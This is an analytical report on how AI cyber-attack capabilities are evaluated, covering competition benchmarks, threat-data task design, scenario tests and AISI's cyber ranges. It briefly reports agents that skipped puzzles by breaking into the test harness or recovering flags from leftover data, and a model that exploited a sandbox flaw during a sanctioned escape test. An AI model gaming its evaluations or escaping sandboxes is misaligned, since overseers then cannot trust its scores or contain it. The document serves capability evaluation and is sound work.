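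Evaluators can also enter models in a live competition, before anyone has published solutions. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, did this twice in March 2025. For the first event, they chose 20 cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles that a model could solve without contacting another machine, and aimed for a difficulty at which their own agent would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19. The second event was an ordinary annual competition with 62 challenges, about two-thirds of which required contact with other machines. The best agent solved 20, which put it in the top 10% of more than 8,000 teams. Because the tasks were live both times, recall of published solutions can't explain the gap between the top solve rates of 95% and 32%. Much of the gap probably comes from how the organizers chose the puzzles, though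 only two of the AI teams entered the second event.

Evaluators can also keep their tasks private. Zhang, Perry and colleagues point out that AISI and OpenAI have used competition tasks that outsiders cannot run. Private tasks stay useful for longer, but nobody else can check whether they are broken or whether the answer leaked in some other way.

### Planted and unseen flaws

In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen published the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks nine American and nine Chinese models by their ability to carry out an intrusion. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the models all scored near the maximum when Booz Allen tested them on a deliberately planted flaw. On a genuine, unseen flaw in a large production library (code that other programs use), all nine frontier models scored zero. One of them analysed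 the right component but classified it as safe.

If this result is typical, results on competition puzzles and other planted flaws greatly overstate what models can do to real software. But it concerns one flaw in one library. Nine models failing on the same target are not nine independent tests, since the target may just have been very hard. The planted flaw may also have been easier for reasons other than being planted, such as the amount of code around it.

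The score of zero is uncertain because, as The Next Web notes, the same paragraph of Booz Allen's report says that Anthropic's frontier models spotted the flaw and that Claude Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The report does not reconcile these statements with the score. Booz Allen also tested the models without supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 in that test, but with a set of hacking tools it rivalled Mythos, which had come first. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting AI-driven attacks, so it has an interest in making models look dangerous. That interest is a reason to be careful with its warnings, but it doesn't explain why it would report that the models failed.

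Other results suggest that models can find unseen flaws if they have enough places to look. In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran two much older models on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. Even GPT-5 therefore succeeded in at most about one project in 20. Suppose that each of Booz Allen's nine models had the same 5% chance on any given library, and that their failures were independent. The chance that all nine would fail on a single library is

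$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. So nine zeros on one target are quite compatible with an ability that would yield dozens of new flaws across a thousand targets. This matters because many attackers can choose their targets, and need only one success. The Next Web also reports that Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month in May 2026. Booz Allen's comparison did not include OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI said that same week had reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity.

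### When models solve nearly everything

Early scores on these benchmarks were low. In 2024 the best model in Zhang, Perry and colleagues' main test solved 17.5% of Cybench, and no model working without hints solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. In Zhu and colleagues' results from early 2025, agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench without a description of the flaw and up to 25% with one. The best result in the original CyberGym tests was 22%, on a random subset of 300 tasks.

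These figures are now out of date. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, lists a score of 90% on CVE-Bench for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That score is for the first version of the benchmark, in which researchers later found faults serious enough to require a revised version. A further revision stopped counting uploading a file as a success and required the attacker to run code on the server instead. One published evaluation also used only 34 of the 40 tasks. Differences in version and task selection cannot explain so large a rise, but small differences between published scores may mean very little.

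By July 2026 many people in the industry considered the public tests saturated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells AI-driven security testing, and the article gives no scores to support his claim.

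Some early scores were probably lower than the models of the time could have achieved. Petrov and Volkov cite InterCode-CTF, an easier set of competition puzzles, on which GPT-4o had scored up to 40%. In earlier work with two colleagues, they had raised GPT-4o's score to 92% in five weeks by giving it better instructions and tools.

Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it can show that a new model has at least the skills tested, but not how much better the model is than earlier ones. If the tasks are independent, a score of 90% on 40 tasks has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from a score of 95%. The last few failures may also be due to broken tasks rather than hard ones.

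CyberGym and BountyBench are partly protected against this because evaluators can make the tasks harder by withholding information. In BountyBench, they can give the model the full report, only its title and the type of flaw, only the type, or nothing. CyberGym has four similar levels, and GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws when it was given no description of them.

### The case for archive tasks

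Archive tasks are cheap to run. A full run of CVE-Bench cost less than $100 in early 2025, and CyberGym cost about $3,000 per model.

These tasks are also reproducible. Each Cybench task comes with a script that solves it, so an evaluator can be confident that a broken server didn't cause a model's failure. Public tasks also let outsiders find runs that wrongly count as successes. During development, one agent skipped a puzzle by getting into the server through the software that ran the test, and another recovered a flag from leftover data. Zhang, Perry and colleagues noticed because they inspected the runs by hand, and they argue that evaluators should publish their code and logs so that others can do the same.

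Different developers can run the same tasks, so their results are at least roughly comparable. The makers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have all reported CyberGym scores. Competition tasks may also come with human solving times, which help relate a model's score to human performance. In Cybench, the fastest team's time on a task ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, though some of these times are estimates based on announcements in chat channels.

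There is a little evidence that archive scores predict the discovery of new flaws. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 both at reproducing CyberGym's old flaws and at finding unknown ones in current software, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are too few to support that conclusion, since two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order half the time. The new flaws were also in projects that OSS-Fuzz covers, and a sanitizer again did the checking, so the comparison doesn't test whether scores predict the discovery of the kinds of flaw that CyberGym leaves out.

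## Tasks built from threat data and past attacks

Competitions and vulnerability records supply tasks, but they contain little information about which attacks people carry out. An evaluator can instead study what attackers have done and look for tasks that test the abilities those attacks required. Google DeepMind published a detailed version of this method in 2025. Irregular and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, have developed other versions.

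### From 12,000 records to 50 challenges

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 recorded instances of attackers using or trying to use AI. The records describe how known state-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, Google's AI model. The team added a CSIS list of significant cyber incidents and data from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins.

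In one instance in these records, somebody researched a published flaw, and in another, somebody wanted to install an Outlook plug-in without the user noticing, so an instance isn't necessarily an attack. The records therefore show where certain groups wanted help from one company's model. Because they can't show how common each kind of attack is and they leave out ordinary criminals, the team needed the other two sources.

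From this material the team selected attack types by prevalence, severity and likely benefit from AI. The last criterion favoured attacks that had depended on human ingenuity, time or rare skills. There is no formula for combining the three, so another team with the same records might have made a different selection. This one chose seven types:

- phishing, which tricks people with fraudulent messages
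- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

Next, the team looked for the stages that cost attackers the most, since AI could save them the most there. It divided each attack into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that is simpler than ATT&CK. After studying Mandiant's reconstructions of attacks, the team asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of 13 real attacks, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. The team priced the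 labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
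| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |

The figures for the last stage depend heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, the stage's average share falls from 18% to 11%, and its average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

All 13 attacks were extreme cases, because the team picked them for their exceptionally high impact. They include Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. The team chose which types of attack to study partly by prevalence, but used these extreme cases to determine which stages were costly. Common attacks may have other bottlenecks. Even among the 13, costs were spread more evenly across stages in the large data breaches than in the other attacks, and none was a denial-of-service attack.

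Finally, the team chose 50 private capture-the-flag challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the existing library of Pattern Labs, the firm now called Irregular, so the threat data guided their selection but not their design. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025 that later ones have far surpassed, could issue only 30 commands per challenge. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones, for a total of 11.

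The overall score of 22% depends on the mix of difficulties, and would be 43% if the four levels counted equally. Neither mix comes from the threat data. The benchmark includes weights for attack techniques based on how common they are, but the published scores are unweighted success rates.

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the model's success rates by skill: 40% for staying hidden, 30% for malware development, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting flaws. They concluded that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion. The warning is reasonable but rests on small numbers. If the rates are shares of challenges, the 6% is one success in 16, and a second success would have doubled it.

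### A basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. A statistician prices the same shopping list at different times and reports how the total changes. An evaluator could likewise estimate how much AI reduces the cost of each attack in the basket. With $q_i$ attacks of type $i$ in the basket, each costing $c_i$ without AI and $c_i'$ with it, the usual formula for a fixed basket would be

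$$I = \frac{\sum_i q_i\,c_i'}{\sum_i q_i\,c_i}$$

This is more useful to defenders than a count of solved puzzles because it indicates which attacks are likely to become easier. But the quantities $q_i$ come from past attacks, and attackers switch to methods that have become easier, just as shoppers switch to goods that have become cheaper.

Suppose the basket contains 99 phishing attacks at $10,000 each and one zero-day attack at $200,000. AI then reduces the cost of a phishing attack to $9,000 and that of a zero-day attack to $3,000. The cost of the basket falls by 25%, from $1.19m to $894,000. But if either attack would serve their purpose, attackers will now prefer zero-days, and 100 of those cost only $300,000, which is 75% less than the original basket. The fixed basket therefore misses most of the fall in cost, and the error is largest when AI changes relative costs the most.

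Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in this way, so they propose to keep updating the attack types, the bottlenecks and the tests. DeepMind expected its old challenges to become too easy and commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a whole attack. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of the 13 new ones. It took an unintended shortcut in two of those 11, though DeepMind's experts thought it could probably have solved both properly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the next model as more capable at cyber tasks but gives no challenge counts.

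The 13 new challenges extended the tests to all seven attack types, which implies the original 50 left out at least one. But the seven types did not change, so the harder tests can't show whether attackers have moved on to other types.

Even a revised basket will be out of date, because a new method enters the records only after attackers have used it and somebody has noticed. Incident reports and threat intelligence are also rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because the trend may have other causes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

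### Nine scenarios from SaferAI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, chose attack scenarios for SaferAI so that experts could estimate the risk from each. They defined each scenario by its actor, target and method of attack (vector), and assumed that the attacker's intent and the target's defences followed from these three.

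For actors, they used an existing scale of five operational capacities, from amateur attempts by hobbyists (OC1) to top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). For targets, they sorted American and British lists of critical sectors into four groups. For vectors, they started with DeepMind's seven types but found that these "do not capture the full sequence of events", since phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack.

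The criticism is fair. DeepMind did divide its attacks into stages, but its seven types are different kinds of thing. Phishing is a way in, malware is a tool, a zero-day is a kind of flaw, and denial of service is a complete attack. One intrusion can therefore belong to several types. DeepMind's examples of phishing include a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot, which would fit equally well under malware. Because the types overlap, nobody can say what share of attacks each accounts for, and a weighted average needs those shares.

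After consulting security experts, Murray and colleagues replaced the list with fuller descriptions of attacks such as ransomware, business email fraud and industrial sabotage. Combining five actors and four groups of targets with only six vectors would give 120 possibilities. The team favoured those that had been prevalent in the past, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those where AI offered a non-negligible advantage, which left nine.

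| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organizations with money or valuable data | Social engineering and business email fraud |
| OC2 | The same | Data theft and extortion, using purchased passwords |
| OC2 | The same | Phishing and password-stealing software, to gain access for sale |
| OC3 | The same | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Small enterprises of this kind | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
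| OC3 | Large enterprises of this kind | The same |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage, moving from office computers to industrial equipment |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | The same |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to spies | Data theft with malware that keeps changing its form |

The list doesn't have to match the real mix of attacks. Each scenario's risk model includes the number of attackers and how often they attack, so a rare scenario can be listed without distorting the total. The two pairs each keep the actor and method the same but change the size of the target, so the team can ask whether AI helps attackers take on larger, better-defended victims. However, six of the nine scenarios concern organizations with money or valuable data, and none concerns the fourth group of targets, transport and emergency services.

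The realism filter is harder to defend. Murray and colleagues, for example, removed the scenario of hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure because hobbyists generally can't do it. But one of evaluators' main worries is that a model will let unskilled people do what only experts could do before. The infrastructure attack in Goemans and colleagues' threat model is close to the scenario that Murray and colleagues removed. AI can make an unrealistic scenario realistic, so the filter should account for realism both with and without AI.

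### Why one typical network isn't enough

Murray and colleagues considered modelling each class of target as a single typical network with an attack tree, a diagram of the series of steps that could lead to the attacker's goal. They rejected this idea for three reasons. One network cannot show how the effects of AI vary between networks. Data on specific network set-ups are sparse. A detailed tree might also need an impossible number of expert estimates, with a risk of fitting the model to details that don't hold elsewhere.

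An invented example shows why variety matters. An attack has two steps. On half of the networks in a class, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and on the other half, each succeeds 10% of the time. The overall success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.41$$

In a network halfway between the two kinds, each step would succeed 50% of the time, so the attack would succeed only $0.5^2 = 0.25$ of the time. This network might look typical because it matches the class average for each step, but its success rate for the whole attack differs from that of the class.

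SaferAI uses ATT&CK tactics instead of choosing a network. For each scenario, the team picks the tactics the attack requires, and experts estimate the chance of success at each one for that class of target. The attack succeeds only if every tactic does. This method can still produce the same error. If the experts give the average chance of 50% for each of the two steps, multiplying them gives 25% again. To get 41%, the estimate for the second step must be for attackers who have completed the first. Their chance is 82%, because most of them are on the easier networks.

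The second and third reasons matter less for an evaluator who builds tests, because the evaluator can simulate a network without historical data about identical networks, and measures the model's success instead of asking experts to guess it. The first reason still applies, and it is a reason to use several dissimilar networks rather than one very detailed one.

### Rebuilding real incidents

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses past attacks to design its tasks. Irregular analyses a real incident to identify the attackers' decisions, the constraints they faced and the conditions in the network. It turns these into an attack tree and notes the abilities and conditions that each step requires. Then it builds an environment in which a model has to make similar decisions. The layout is new and private, so a model gains little from remembering news reports of the original attack.

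Irregular can use the tree to test at three levels. A task covers a single skill, a path covers one branch of the tree, and a campaign covers the whole attack with several possible routes. Some environments include security monitoring that reacts to the attacker. Others have simulated employees who vary in how easily they fall for tricks, or meeting recordings of someone reading out a password.

These details address a weakness of isolated puzzles. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model, found that it was good at some individual tasks but solved none of the scenarios. GPT-5.4-Thinking later completed some, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate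 of 28% across attempts. It also solved all 22 medium and hard single-objective challenges at least once. An evaluator who used only those challenges would have missed how often the model fails at longer operations.

It is less clear how well the scenarios represent real attacks. In its description, Irregular doesn't name the incidents or explain how it selected them, and secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing an environment with the incident it is based on. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, which introduced its scenario tests, refers to "several examples of impactful real-world cyber attacks". That suggests the firm chose extreme cases rather than typical ones. Eleven scenarios built from such cases can show whether a model can run a complex operation, but the 28% is not an estimate of its success rate in real attacks.

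Irregular also supplied both sets of challenges for DeepMind. If its designers misunderstand how attackers work, the error could affect the tests of both Google's and OpenAI's models, so agreement between the two sets of results is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What past attacks leave out

All three methods depend on records of attacks by people, which include only attacks that someone thought worth attempting and someone else detected.

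Records of past attacks overrepresent the kinds that victims detect easily. Victims learn of ransomware because the attacker demands payment, but they may never notice a skilled spy. If victims detect 80% of 90 noisy attacks and 10% of 10 stealthy ones, the records will contain 72 noisy attacks and one stealthy one. Stealthy attacks will then appear to make up 1.4% of the total instead of 10%. An evaluator who knew the detection rates could correct for this, but nobody knows the rate for stealthy attacks.

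The other filter is more troublesome because AI changes which attacks are worth attempting. If an attack costs $100,000 and brings in $60,000, criminals won't attempt it, so even thorough investigators will find no record of it. If AI reduces the cost to $20,000, the attack becomes profitable.

A test of GPT-5.6 Sol gave an example of the kind of attack that may become worthwhile. Irregular had told the model to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. In the history of the sandbox's source code, the model found a repair that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It inferred that the installed version still had the flaw, and it had a working attack five hours after the repair appeared. The developers released the repaired version four days later. Skilled people can do this too, but few have the resources to watch thousands of projects for every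 small repair, while an attacker with enough AI agents might.

This attack could fit under zero-days in DeepMind's list, so broad categories offer some protection against surprises. The bottlenecks offer less protection because the survey measured each stage's cost to a human expert, and different stages may be difficult for AI models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, often failed because it used the wrong command options, a problem that would hardly appear in an estimate of a Google specialist's costs.

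Still, past attacks are a reasonable guide to the near future. In DeepMind's records, attackers mostly used AI for familiar work such as research, scripting and writing emails, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 mainly added speed and scale. However, that evidence is over a year old, and it too covers only detected activity. Older data are preferable for SaferAI's purpose, because it wanted a baseline without AI, and figures from before attackers widely adopted AI are closer to that baseline than current ones.

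Better records of past attacks would help evaluators weight the tasks in their baskets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current knowledge of attacks as scattered across incident reports, case studies and intelligence products that frame them inconsistently. It proposes a shared dataset that would record the same facts about each operation, including the attacker's abilities and constraints, the target's defences and the outcome. Evaluators could then compare cases and revise their baskets more quickly.

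The combinations that a realism filter rejects are a better starting point for attacks that nobody has found worthwhile. An evaluator could take one, such as a hobbyist attacking a power station, identify the steps the hobbyist can't do, and test whether a model can supply them.

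## Simulated networks and real systems as test cases

Short challenges test skills separately, so they can't show whether a model can combine those skills into an attack. An evaluator can test this by building a large network and having the model attack it from start to finish. This takes so much work that the evaluator ends up with one case instead of dozens. The case includes things that short challenges leave out, such as deciding what to try next and recovering from mistakes, but the result depends on the details of that network.

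A long attack also magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and that a model gets one independent try at each. If each step succeeds 94% of the time, the whole attack succeeds

$$0.94^{32} \approx 0.14$$

or 14% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are too low, but real results show a similar pattern. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on the firm's single-objective network attack challenges, and GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, averaged 100%. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. An evaluator with only the short challenges would have seen two models that were almost equally good at attacking networks.

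### How AISI designs a range

AISI started with capture-the-flag challenges, and in 2025 Ghanem explained why it was moving to ranges. Most challenges use only Linux servers. The machines are usually all visible to one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. There are few false leads and little tedious searching, because competition players would find them boring. Ghanem thinks, however, that tedious work is probably one of the bottlenecks most worth measuring. Very few challenges include good defensive monitoring, and Ghanem said evading it was probably the first skill he would want to check.

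Existing ranges didn't suit AISI either. Those built to train people often demonstrate a single flaw and give the player little chance to go wrong. Some software can assemble many ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses, but Ghanem argues that it is hard to make the parts form a coherent story this way. AISI chose to build fewer, more detailed ranges. It builds each one from virtual machines (simulated computers) on powerful physical servers, which gives its engineers close control over the network and lets them run unpatched software safely.

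AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks whose weaknesses form a chain of attack steps. Because the designers know the steps, they can give partial credit to a model that completes only some of them. Ghanem also recommended automated graders that read the logs and identify where models get stuck.

### What each range stands for

The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company network, and Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, which represents a company network with stronger security controls and in which the designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

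In May 2026 AISI reported results for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, this version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The same article reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, while gentic.news reports two successes.

| Range | Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks |
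|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
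| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

The Cooling Tower result vindicates AISI's caution in April about Mythos Preview's failure there.

### Inside Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked on the simulation with SpecterOps for five months, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-security agency, reviewed the design.

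Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the network as having three separate parts, for corporate, management and research computers. Its protections include single sign-on (one login for many services), a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. The models started with a network connection but no login details. AISI gave them the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part, with no further guidance.

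GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared building a test with passing it, by setting those five hours against the five months spent building the range. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network. The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

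When designers plant a route into a network, they know that an attack is possible, so a model that fails has missed something. Zero Energy had no planted route, and nobody knew of a way in beforehand, so if every model had failed, the network might have been secure. The Astra models found a route, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, though AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Without a planted route, however, evaluators have no planned steps for which to give partial credit, so a score of zero doesn't show how close Sol came to succeeding.

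According to AISI, the Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. The difference may be partly due to the range, because a model that can follow a planted route has little reason to do original research. Earlier models may therefore have had some of this ability without needing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same network suggest that the models also improved.

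### Easier or harder than a typical network?

AISI's engineers misconfigured the router, which let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first taking over the machines on the outside. The models still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got a foothold. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so the mistake isn't unrealistic, but it let the models skip a stage that AISI had meant to test.

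Zero Energy differs from a typical company network in other ways. AISI's report lists most of these differences, and the right-hand column below gives their likely effect on an attacker.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Access to internal services from the start | Easier |
| No people monitoring or responding | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects login secrets turned off | Easier |
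| Software updates only from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully updated network, but many companies are further behind |
| Expert-reviewed defences and no planted route | Harder |
| No old, neglected systems | Harder |
| No internet access for the model | Harder |
| No real users | Mixed: nobody to trick, but nobody to notice anything odd |
| Small network | Mixed: fewer ways in, but less to search |
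| No cloud services | Unclear, because the attack would be different |

The Windows feature was off because it didn't work well with virtual machines nested inside one another. AISI had chosen nested machines to make its ranges more realistic, but this made the range less realistic in another respect.

Counting the rows wouldn't show whether the test was easier overall, because some of these features matter much more than others. The lack of a security team is probably the most important. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a team most of a day to notice it. Irregular tests evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on those challenges, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges may not closely resemble a live security team, but the scores suggest that Zero Energy left out a skill in which the newer model had hardly improved.

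Many real networks have weaker settings, older machines and worse maintenance than the simulated one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

So success on Zero Energy is strong evidence about another network only if that network is no harder in any way that matters to the attack. A small firm with its own Windows servers, looser settings and no security staff probably qualifies, if the attacker already has a foothold. A firm with alert staff doesn't qualify, even if its settings are looser. A firm that manages its accounts through a cloud service doesn't either, because the models would have to attack something that Zero Energy didn't contain. AISI says that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today". Zero Energy is therefore hard but not typical, and its result may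 apply directly to only a minority of companies.

Haigh said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. That judgement depends as much on the NCSC's knowledge of real networks as on the test, because twelve successes on one network can't show how many others resemble it.

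AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a description of the models' ability, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might let them do more. But the results don't set a minimum success rate against real companies, where a security team could push the rate well below 100%.

The results also don't show what a member of the public could do with these models, because AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off. This limitation would matter less if similar models became available without safeguards. Haigh expects this during 2027, because AISI has found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag the frontier by four to six months. But AISI warned that this finding was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability, starting with Mythos Preview, which makes Haigh's date less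 certain than the lag suggests.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Comparing the two positions is close to Seawright and Gerring's "most similar" design, because the two versions will differ mainly in where the model starts. If models succeed from inside and fail from outside, AISI will know that getting in is the obstacle.

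### More runs or more networks

The 12 successes are strong evidence of GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability on Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence of its reliability on other networks. If it could solve the range only 78% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so its true success rate there is probably higher.

Suppose a model can always take over half of all hardened networks and can never take over the rest. An evaluator who picks one network at random and runs the model on it 12 times is equally likely to see 12 successes or 12 failures. Neither result is close to the true success rate of 50% across all hardened networks, and further runs on the same network will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

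In general, an evaluator who tests $K$ randomly chosen networks with $R$ runs on each will estimate the average success rate with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{KR}}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance in success rates between networks and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance between runs on the same network. More runs reduce only the second term. If the model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the networks and 10% of the time on the others, $\tau^2$ is 0.16 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.09. Ten runs on one network then give a standard error of 0.41, and a thousand runs reduce it only to 0.40. One run on each of ten networks gives 0.16.

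Evaluators do many runs on few networks because a run takes far fewer resources than building a network. At the median cost, 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, while building another network like Zero Energy could take five months.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator chooses networks at random, but AISI uses networks designed for the purpose. These may resemble each other more than real networks do, partly because the same people work on them. In a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the firm with designing and building the ranges for its earlier research, which included The Last Ones. If SpecterOps' experts tend to overlook the same kind of weakness, a model that finds it once may find it in every range.

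Repeated runs are still useful, because reliability matters to an attacker. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time, if the attempts are independent. That is good enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure alerts the defenders. Ten runs are also too few to measure small improvements. Claude Mythos Preview rose from 3 successes to 6 on The Last Ones, but two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance.

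### Real products without planted flaws

Irregular's FrontierCyber has many more cases, with 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a security objective, and Irregular can verify whether the model achieved it. As in Zero Energy, there is no planted flaw or prepared route. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, while others can involve exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up.

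Irregular can't be sure how hard a challenge is until something solves it, so it groups the challenges by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The predictions were poor for every group except Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The groups may contain different kinds of product, or what makes a target hard for human experts may affect models less. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on the Easy challenges, where it failed 86% of the time, would have been wrong to expect it to do worse on the Hard ones.

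The Elite challenges are the exception, but there can't be many of them. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved at most 17% of any group, so it would have needed about 200 challenges outside the Elite group to reach a total of 34. That leaves at most about 30 Elite challenges. The published figures also count only fully solved challenges, so two models could both score zero and still differ greatly. AISI's step counts on The Last Ones would show such a difference.

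Real software is awkward to use as a test because it keeps changing. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw between two evaluations, the second model faces a harder target. Irregular avoided this problem by testing both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark. But Irregular is reporting the new flaws to the manufacturers, and once the flaws are public, a later model could solve the old snapshot by remembering them rather than finding them.

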